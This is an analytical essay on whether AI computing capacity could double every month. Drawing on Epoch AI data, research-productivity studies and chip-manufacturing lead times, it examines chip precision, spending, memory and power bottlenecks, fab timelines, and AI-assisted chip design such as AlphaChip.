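The two rows for speed per chip differ partly because of what counts as an operation. Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* explains that formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and computing to process. AI developers found that their models work well with fairly imprecise numbers, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second.

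A single H100 therefore has several speeds, all of them in Epoch AI's data:

| Type of arithmetic on an H100 | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 6.7 × 10^13 |
| 16-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| 16-bit on tensor cores | 9.9 × 10^14 |

Tensor cores are circuits built specifically to multiply grids of numbers, the main operation in AI. Speed rises almost 15-fold from the first row to the last. The shorter numbers account for a factor of two, and the tensor cores account for the rest.

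In 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's H100, released in September 2022, is about seven times as fast as its P100 of April 2016, a doubling every 2.3 years. Comparing the P100's 32-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed on tensor cores gives a ratio of about 106 and a doubling time of less than one year. The second comparison reflects a real gain, since developers did switch to 16-bit arithmetic and their models did train faster. But it combines steady progress in chip-making with two changes that nobody can repeat every year, the move to 16-bit arithmetic and the addition of tensor cores.

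Published comparisons do not always make clear which arithmetic precision they use. According to Epoch AI's overview, the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. But the H100 costs six times as much and is about fifty times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so at that precision it performs only eight or nine times as much per dollar. The most likely explanation for the remaining factor of two is that the comparison uses the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

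Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so shorter numbers can make chips about eight times faster in total. According to the overview, there is little or no room to go further. Two more halvings would reach one bit per number, the minimum possible. The 1.7-year figure for price-performance largely avoids this problem because it multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

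### Kurzweil's shrinking doubling times

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument that the doubling time itself shrinks. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he estimated that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he was writing. His series runs from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. He argued that Moore's law is only the latest stage of a longer trend, and that another technology will take over when Moore's law ends.

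The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi disagreed, arguing in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that people had extended the law from the number of components on a chip to processor performance and the economics of computing, and that the common versions did not fit the data. The following year he responded directly to Kurzweil, objecting that whether progress was accelerating depended on what one chose to measure. Kurzweil replied that transistor counts and clock speeds each capture only part of the improvement, and that price-performance matters most because it combines them.

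Kurzweil later listed doubling times in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled every 2.0 years and clock speed every 2.7, while the price of a transistor halved every 1.6. His fastest-improving measure of processor progress was the cost of a transistor cycle (one transistor switching once), which halved every 1.1 years. This is another composite, in which cheaper transistors contributed 1/1.6 of a halving per year and faster clocks 1/2.7, for a total of almost exactly one halving per year.

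Clock speeds stopped rising within about two years of the book's publication. After that, the cost of a transistor cycle could fall only as fast as the price of transistors. At the rate Kurzweil lists for transistor prices, this cost went from halving about every year back to halving every 1.6 years.

Broader measures of price-performance don't show yearly doubling either. If computation per dollar had doubled every year from 2006 to 2021, it would have risen about 33,000-fold, but at the rate Epoch AI measured for GPUs it rose about 70-fold. The same study cites an AI Impacts estimate that ordinary processors have improved tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or doubled every 2.3 years. If that series runs to 2019, when AI Impacts published it, it contains about 34 doublings. Kurzweil's figures would place 11 of them before 1966. The other 23 would be spread over the 53 years from 1966 to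 2019, again one every 2.3 years.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a rate close to Kurzweil's. Epoch AI found this "strongly overstated" as a description of the whole period.

Tuomi's objection has held up well. In one earlier study that Epoch AI summarises, the price-performance of GPUs doubled every 4.4, 3.0 or 1.8 years, depending on the type of arithmetic. In another, the price-performance of ordinary processors doubled every 1.7 years when measured in instructions and every 2.3 years when measured in floating-point operations. Kurzweil was right that parallel chips would take over when single fast processors stalled, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. However, his argument also depends on each new technology improving faster than the last, and GPUs have not clearly done so.

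### The research effort behind Moore's law

The work needed for each doubling can increase greatly even when the doubling time stays constant. In the 1997 interview, Moore told Scientific American that things his engineers "used to do relatively casually now take teams of Ph.D.s". Intel was spending about $2.5 billion on research that year, up from $1.9 billion the year before.

Hanson asked in 1998 whether anyone had figures on this. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb later produced some in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, the growth rate was about 35% a year throughout, which is a doubling every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by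 the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. This number rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher was contributing about an eighteenth as much to it by the end of the period.

Thorstad uses this result to argue against the intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it, where the easy fish go first and each catch takes longer. Chips are one of several examples. Another is drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He sees no reason to think improving AI would be an exception, even if AI researchers have advantages over human ones. He also regards the historical pace of Moore's law as unsustainable, because nobody can keep multiplying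 labour and capital like this.

The result refutes one premise of Yudkowsky's series, that each doubling takes the same amount of work. In the growth model of the previous section, with λ = 1 (twice the researchers make twice the progress), the 18-fold rise in research implies that β is about 0.19. With that β, research held at its 1971 level would have produced about 10 doublings by 2014 instead of 21 or 22, and by then each doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

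But harder problems do not rule out an explosion, because research input can rise faster than difficulty does. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort doubled only about 4.2 times. The ratio is the returns to research:

*r* = 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5

If research effort grew steadily, so that cumulative effort grew at the same rate as yearly effort, each doubling of the transistor count needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. If AI systems did all the research, and their research capacity rose in proportion to the number of transistors per chip, each doubling would supply 100% more effort. Progress would accelerate even though every researcher's productivity kept falling. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, but β would have to be at least as large as λ to prevent acceleration in a closed loop.

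Even with an *r* of 5, the pace is uncertain. If λ is 1, λ − β is about 0.8, and chips must improve roughly 50-fold for the doubling time to fall from two years to one month. If λ is only 0.5, the same *r* makes λ − β about 0.4, and the required improvement is around 2,700-fold. The spending data are not enough to determine which value of λ is right, because they show only how research effort and difficulty balanced out over the whole period.

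The estimate also covers only transistor counts from 1971 to 2014. Clock speed barely improved after 2007 despite years of further research, so *r* for clock speed was close to zero. If transistors are now nearing the limit that Brooks compares to a single grain of sand, *r* for transistor counts could fall the same way, and an average over 1971 to 2014 would not predict it. The closed loop is also a strong assumption, because semiconductor companies spend part of their research budgets on test wafers, instruments and factory time, and a faster chip does not automatically supply more of those.

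## How fast the world's AI computing capacity is growing

Companies can get more computing power by buying more chips, without waiting for better ones. The world's AI computing capacity has therefore grown much faster than chips have improved, but far too slowly to double every month.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers, mostly from company accounts. Its *Methodology* describes the steps. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter ($102.3 billion in the year to January 2025), and its executives indicate roughly how much came from each type of chip. Epoch AI divides the revenue from each type by the chip's price to estimate how many were sold.

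Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion of B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 chips. A B300 can do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips add 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies. Google orders its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts. It then divides that spending by an estimated cost per chip plus Broadcom's profit margin to get the number of chips. The figures for Amazon's chips depend mainly on one disclosure by Amazon, and those for Huawei's chips depend mainly on outside analysts.

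Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which is about 15% too low.

Estimates for other companies are less reliable. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026, new information from Amazon cut the estimated number of its Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Two months earlier, revised assumptions had raised the estimated capacity of Google's chips by 36%. Errors like these affect totals more than growth rates. If an estimate is 30% too high in every quarter, the growth rate is still correct. The growth rate is wrong when the error changes over time, for example because customers switch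 to a new chip later than modeled.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database also counts chips sold, not chips running, and it does not subtract retired chips. Retirements make little difference while sales are growing this fast, but installation delays matter more. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold chips totaling about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, but only about 12 million if they take six.

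### The measured doubling times

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6 times | under 5 months |
| Capacity sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Compute stock | 2025 | about 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Largest single site, by computing capacity | since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
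| Largest single site, by power | since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Training compute, leading language models | since 2020 | about 5 times | about 5 months |
| Training compute, selected results | 2012–2018 | about 11 times | 3.5 months |

In January 2026, Epoch AI presented the 3.3-fold figure as growth in total available capacity, but obtained it by fitting a trend to the capacity sold each quarter. It therefore measures growth in quarterly sales, as does the 2.5-fold figure that Epoch AI published in October 2026. The older figure is higher mainly because its period includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. In the underlying data, quarterly sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later.

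Growth was not that fast before the rush either. An earlier series from Epoch AI shows the total computing power of Nvidia's chips growing 2.3-fold a year since 2019, a doubling every ten months, and that average includes part of the H100 boom. Growth jumped for about a year and then fell back to roughly its old pace. If doubling times were shrinking steadily towards a month, growth should have been fastest in the period since 2024.

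Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not yet reported any revenue from Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

In *Data Insights* on 18 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. Two weeks earlier, it found that Broadcom's TPU deliveries had doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the average chip became about a fifth more powerful. This is the fastest growth in the recent data, but it covers one supplier in one quarter, while that supplier was changing to a better chip. Nvidia's sales jumped in the same way when the H100 arrived, but they did not keep growing at that pace.

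The compute stock responds to changes in sales growth with a delay. According to Epoch AI, it tripled in 2025, from roughly 7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million, so companies bought about 13 million that year. If they buy 2.5 times as much in 2026, they will add about 33 million and the stock will reach 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a boom, but its growth rate gradually approaches that of sales.

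None of these doubling times is near a month. One figure in Epoch AI's data does double in about a month, OpenAI researchers' spending on AI coding agents, but it measures how heavily people use the chips, not how many chips there are.

### The largest sites

The size of the largest AI data centre has also grown quickly. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX) built in Memphis, was the largest in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, with the equivalent of about 760,000. That is almost three doublings in 21 months, which matches the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI calculates. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2, another SpaceX site, as the largest.

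The world's AI capacity grows 3.3-fold a year measured by computing power, but only 2.3-fold measured by electrical power, which means doubling every ten months. Better chips explain the difference, since the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves about 1.4-fold a year, the same as the ratio between the two growth rates.

The record for the largest single site is a poor measure of the world's total, because a company can break it by putting more of its chips in one place. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, holds only about a twentieth as much capacity as all the chips sold by the end of 2025. The known plans for later sites also imply slower growth. The largest of them, Meta's Hyperion, is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, 18 months after Colossus 2's date, which is a doubling every ten months. But Epoch AI finds sites through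 satellite images and permits, and some company may be planning a larger one that doesn't yet appear in either.

### Training compute since OpenAI's 2018 finding

Training compute has grown faster than any of these measures of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Growth is slightly slower over a longer period and a wider range of models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable models, or a doubling about every six months.

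OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that training compute was doubling every 3.5 months, but that pace did not continue. If it had, training compute would have grown about 145,000-fold in the five years after 2020. It actually grew about fivefold a year, which comes to about 3,000-fold over the same period, roughly 46 times less.

A training run 46 times the size of Grok 4's would take 2.3 × 10^28 operations, which would have been close to impossible in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other AI developer. If those chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the run would take all of them more than a year, leaving none for experiments or customers.

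Training compute is growing fivefold a year and the supply of chips only 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share of the world's chips doubles each year. On the same assumption about speed, and if the run lasted three months, Grok 4 needed about 160,000 H100s. That is a little over 1% of the 12 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by mid-2025. If the share kept doubling every year, it would reach 100% in about six years.

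Developers will run into limits sooner than that, because each has only part of the stock and needs most of its share for other things. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research spending went to experiments, not to the final training of a model.

For now, the leading developers are taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or a doubling about every six months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies together start with 20% of the world's capacity. If they quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples, they have about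 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip factories can increase the world's supply.

### More money or better chips

The capacity that companies buy in a quarter is their spending multiplied by the performance each dollar buys. Epoch AI's price-performance data include spending on each type of chip, so the two factors can be separated. In 2025 dollars, quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $22 billion at the start of 2024 and $60 billion at the end of 2025.

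| Period | Spending, growth per year | Performance per dollar, growth per year | Capacity bought, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 5.9 times | 1.03 times | 6.1 times |
| First quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| Whole period | 2.7 times | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |

Almost all of the 2023 boom came from higher spending. Buyers spent about six times as much and got hardly any more computing per dollar. Over the whole period, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings.

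Since early 2024 the two factors have been nearly equal, but that comparison overstates the chips' contribution, because the period starts just before the switch to Blackwell and ends just after it. If price-performance grew at its average of 49% a year, and spending grew at about 70%, the rate Epoch AI reports for the largest cloud companies' capital budgets, the capacity bought would grow 1.49 × 1.7 = 2.5-fold a year, which matches the newest trend. If budgets stopped growing, the capacity bought each quarter would double only about every 20 months, instead of every nine.

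The most powerful individual machines followed the same pattern. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their cost doubled every 13 months. Performance per dollar therefore improved by only about a third each year.

Counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar answer. Nvidia sold about 152,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. The number sold per quarter rose 6.8-fold, and the average capacity of each chip rose 3.8-fold. But a single Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, while an H100 contains one. The number of these pieces sold per quarter rose more than 12-fold, and the average capacity of each rose only about twofold. Some of the apparent progress in chip design is therefore just more silicon per chip, which factories still have to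 make.

### What monthly doubling would cost

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Not all of it pays for chips, or even for AI, but it indicates how much money the largest buyers have committed. If the capacity they add each month were to double every month while prices stayed the same, their monthly spending would have to double every month too.

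| Months of doubling | Spending, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.7 trillion |
| 2 | $2.9 trillion |
| 4 | $11.6 trillion |
| 6 | $46 trillion |
| 7 | $93 trillion |
| 8 | $186 trillion |

World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so before the end of the eighth month, four companies would be spending more than the whole world produces. At the current rate of improvement, a dollar would buy about 30% more computing by then, which would delay that point by less than two weeks. With weekly doubling, the companies would reach it in the eighth week.

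For capacity to double every month on a fixed budget, price-performance would have to double every month instead of every 1.7 years. Otherwise, spending would have to keep rising, and the whole economy would have to grow at a comparable speed to afford it.

Even today's growth in spending can't continue for long. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in about four and a half years. For computing capacity to keep quadrupling every year, spending would have to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. According to the article, this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

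Growth depends heavily on the budgets of five companies (the four above and Oracle), which Epoch AI estimates owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Once it does, they have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. Investors have so far been willing, and Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading AI companies.

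### Shortages of memory, packaging and electricity

The more immediate obstacle is making enough chips and connecting them to power. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised type made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and then joins processor and memory in a single package. The slowest of these steps limits how fast output can grow.

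Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a Micron executive said the gap between supply and demand was the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry. By May 2026, memory had risen to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Packaging is a separate limit, so production can grow only if there is enough memory and TSMC can package the additional chips.

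Rental prices show that supply has become tight. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though computing normally gets cheaper every year. Five days later, in *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI estimated that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them. It warned that a shortage was probably near, especially for AI agents that work through long documents or tasks.

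Electricity limits how many of the delivered chips can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* called power a key constraint in late 2025, and says one gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes. A site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, at a capital cost of $35 billion.

According to the power ratings in Epoch AI's sales data, the AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 would draw about 2 gigawatts at full load. Data centres use roughly twice as much power as their chips alone, because of servers, networks and cooling, so these chips needed about 4 gigawatts. If the computing capacity sold grew 2.5-fold over the next year and efficiency improved by 40%, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2026 needed about 7 gigawatts. After three monthly doublings from that level,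 the chips sold in a quarter would need more than 50 gigawatts at the same efficiency. All the world's AI data centres together draw tens of gigawatts.

These shortages also weaken the link between spending and capacity. When buyers compete for a fixed supply of memory, part of any increase in their budgets goes to higher prices, so the number of chips grows more slowly than spending.

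## Whether AI can speed up chip design and manufacture

Monthly doubling of computing power would require AI to change how chips are designed and made, so that chips improve and factories multiply much faster than people could manage alone. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. One is a software loop, in which AI writes better AI programs for existing chips.

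In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Better chips then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build chip factories, whose chips run more AI and control more robots.

### How strong the hardware loops could be

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from an earlier estimate that recent hardware research had an *r* of about 5, which matches the figure calculated above from Bloom and his co-authors' data. That estimate counts every research input, including equipment. They estimate that if human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, doubling the thinking alone gives an *r* of about 3. They double this to 6 because better chips can both run more copies of an AI and be used to train a more capable one. They then reduce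 it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and a little further because many chip experts think the current technology is nearing its limits. They conclude that *r* is still well above 1, and give this loop a roughly 65% chance of accelerating progress by itself.

The step from 5 to 3 is the most doubtful, because it implies that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Doubling an input with a 60% share multiplies total research input by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, however often it has doubled before. By this formula, a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of test wafers would have 63 times the research input. But if every experiment needs a wafer, most of those researchers will be unable to run experiments, and *r* for thinking alone falls towards zero.

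The next generation of chip-making is also a reason to make a larger reduction for approaching limits. TSMC began high-volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and plans to start mass production of the next one, A14, in 2028. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), A14 will fit almost 20% more logic into the same area and use 25–30% less power at the same speed. At that pace, density would take roughly ten years to double. Each generation also needs more expensive factories. TSMC's finance chief said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that building capacity for a given number of wafers costs substantially more at 2 nanometres than at 3, and will cost more still for A14.

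In the production loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an *r* of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises *r*. Scarce raw materials could lower *r*, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Davidson and colleagues give this loop about an 80% chance of accelerating progress by itself. The loop requires robots that can build a chip factory without human labour, and nobody has built such robots yet.

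They add the values of *r* when several loops work together, and estimate a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles and, like any estimate of *r*, don't show when acceleration would happen.

### From a design to a working chip

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Preparing a design for an advanced process | 2–3 years |
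| Ramping up production of an approved design | 1–2 years |
| Processing a wafer | 12 weeks on average, 14–20 for advanced processes |
| Testing the wafer and cutting it up | 1–4 weeks |
| Packaging, assembly and final testing | about 8 weeks |
| Installing the chip in a data centre | 3–6 months |
| Building a chip factory | 2–3 years |
| Ramping up a new factory | 1–2 years |

The first two figures come from C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, who was explaining why a rival could not quickly take his customers. Before mass production, engineers make test chips, look for faults and correct the design or the process, which can take more than a year. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's proposed chip-making project, Terafab, aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. Musk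 acknowledged that the schedule was very uncertain.

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory builds many chips at once, layer by layer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, published the wafer processing times in 2021. After processing, workers test the wafer and cut it into separate chips, and a packaging line joins these to their memory. Epoch AI assumes that a chip ships about ten weeks after its wafer is finished (range 8 to 14 weeks). In a separate analysis, it estimated that the processor is manufactured about 16 weeks before shipment.

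A chip with a finished design takes 36 weeks, or about eight months, to go from blank silicon to useful work, assuming 13 weeks for the wafer, ten for the steps up to shipment and 13 for installation. Its data centre also needs electricity, and cloud companies told Wei that they had started working on the power supply for their current data centres five or six years earlier. Some projects have gone much faster. xAI says it built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days by taking over a factory building and bringing in gas turbines.

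New factories take longest. In April, Wei told analysts on a call held by TSMC (2026) that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". TSMC had good reason to hurry because it could not meet demand, and it planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year. It had brought its schedule forward in Arizona, where workers had finished constructing the second factory by January 2026. High-volume production there is due to begin in the third quarter of 2027, at least 18 months later, because the company first has to install and adjust the machines.

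The scarcest of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML makes them, a few dozen a year, and customers typically wait a year or more for delivery. Each contains mirrors and lasers from specialised suppliers, which also have to expand if ASML is to make more machines.

### What fast doubling requires of a factory

A slow process can still support fast growth if factories start enough wafers in advance. Suppose a wafer takes *L* weeks to process and output doubles every *T* weeks. The wafers that factories start today will be finished in *L* weeks, when output must be 2^(*L*/*T*) times as high, so factories must start 2^(*L*/*T*) wafers for every one they finish today.

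| From blank wafer to | Weeks | Monthly doubling | Weekly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished wafer | 13 | 8 | 8,192 |
| Shipped chip | 23 | about 40 | 8.4 million |
| Working chip in a data centre | 36 | about 320 | 69 billion |

The last two columns show how many chips factories must start for each one that reaches the stage in the first column. At the current pace, the capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months. This requires factories to start only about 26% more wafers than they finish, even if all of that growth comes from making more chips rather than better ones.

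Factories would also have to hold many more unfinished wafers. At constant output, a factory whose wafers each take 13 weeks to finish has 13 weeks' worth of output in process. If output doubled every month, it would have about 44 weeks' worth at today's rate of output, and if output doubled every week, about 227 years' worth.

Factories could start more AI chips by making fewer chips for phones and computers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025. Monthly doubling requires factories to start eight times as many wafers as they finish, so those four companies would need 96% of all advanced wafer production, leaving almost no room for the next month's growth. Weekly doubling would require them to start about 63 million wafers in one week, roughly 19 times the world's annual output of advanced wafers.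 The same companies already used over 90% of the available advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so less than 10% could be diverted from other customers.

Once existing production lines are full, further growth depends on new factories, which take two years to build. Computing power that doubled every month would grow 17-million-fold in that time, so construction on that scale would have to be under way already.

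Packaging shows how fast capacity can grow when companies try hard to remove a bottleneck. According to industry analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity for the packaging that most AI chips use rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. The analysts expected about 100,000 by the end of 2026. These figures imply a doubling time of nine months in the first year, 13 in the second and a forecast 23 in the third. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI processors would grow by more than half each year from 2024 to 2029, doubling about every 18 months.

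### Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Intel

None of these timings include AI that can replace engineers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, written in 2008, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could not copy the technology. He guessed that the effect would be small, with a doubling taking 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18, because he doubted that computing power was what held the engineers back.

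One commenter objected that designing a modern chip requires simulating it on a modern computer. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers together and hardly notice the cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. A later example suggests that both had a point. Before a factory can print a chip, computers must calculate how light will distort each pattern and correct for it. In 2023, Nvidia said that its software and graphics chips could cut this calculation from two weeks to eight hours for each mask, the plate that carries a pattern. Engineers value that saving, but each wafer still spends months in the factory.

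The result changes in Yudkowsky's other scenario, where the engineers themselves run on the chips they design. Chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. He compared the difference to that between buying a single bond, which adds a little income each year, and reinvesting the income so that it compounds. AIs that do research are closer to this scenario than Intel's engineers were, because they do run on chips. But if robots and sensors are the bottleneck, he wrote, their rate of improvement limits how fast the work can go.

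Hanson disagreed in the comments, arguing that growth factors can reinforce each other in a loop without growth getting any faster. Whether sped-up researchers would cause acceleration was therefore an open question. He called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. Those models normally include capital, which in chip-making means factories and machines. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop with poor enough returns would grow more slowly than ordinary progress. Hanson's objection is stronger for chip production, where researchers need so much equipment, than for pure design work.

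### AI in chip design so far

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to automate part of chip design. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes how it decides where to put the large components, mostly blocks of memory, in a section of a chip. It places them one at a time and is scored on estimated wire length and crowding. By practising on many layouts, it learns which placements score well. The researchers trained it on 20 sections of Google's chips, then compared its layouts for five other sections with those of human engineers and an existing program. It needed less than six hours for work that could take engineers months, and they reported layouts as good as or better than the human ones.

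Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, disputed this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt the method, tested it on publicly available chip designs and found that older techniques and a commercial program usually did as well or better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the initial training on other chips, used far less computing power and tested the method on older types of chip. The missing training is a serious flaw in the comparison, since the method is supposed to improve with experience, but outsiders could not fully repeat Google's experiment because its training examples were confidential.

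Google has kept using the system on successive AI chips. By Google's own figures, AlphaChip laid out 10 sections of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium, with wiring that was on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in human layouts. These results show that the tool is useful to Google, but not that it beats the best commercial software or that whole chips were finished months earlier. Layout is only one of many tasks in designing a chip, and engineers work on several at once.

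AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer code and keeps the ones that score best in automatic tests. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google planned to include the change in a coming AI chip. But its developers reported that conventional design software had found the same saving at a later stage, so in this case AlphaEvolve did not improve the final chip.

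Verification, which means checking before manufacture that a design does what it should, could matter more. In a 2024 Wilson Research Group survey for Siemens, only 14% of chip projects got a working product from their first manufactured version. A fault found only in the finished chip can require another round of wafer processing, so finding it earlier saves months of factory time as well as engineering work.

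Language models were still poor at chip design in 2025. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, by Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia, tested them on 783 tasks that hardware engineers wrote in the languages used to describe circuits. The best models solved no more than 34% of the code-writing tasks at the first attempt and had particular trouble with verification. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

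The measured gain in manufacturing is much smaller. Wei said in January 2026 that AI had improved productivity in TSMC's own factories by 1% or 2%. That is worth a lot of money to a company with yearly revenue of $122 billion, but if output had to double every month, a one-off gain of 2% would provide less than a day of that growth.

### The steps that faster thinking could shorten

AI could shorten design and verification the most, because these consist largely of reasoning and simulation. By Wei's figures, a new chip takes two to three years of preparation and one to two years of ramping up. If AI did all the preparation instantly, the total would fall from 3–5 years to 1–2 years, making the process about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. This overstates the possible speedup, because some of the preparation consists of making and measuring test chips, which AI could not do instantly. Companies already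 work on several generations at once, so new chips could still arrive more often than these figures suggest.

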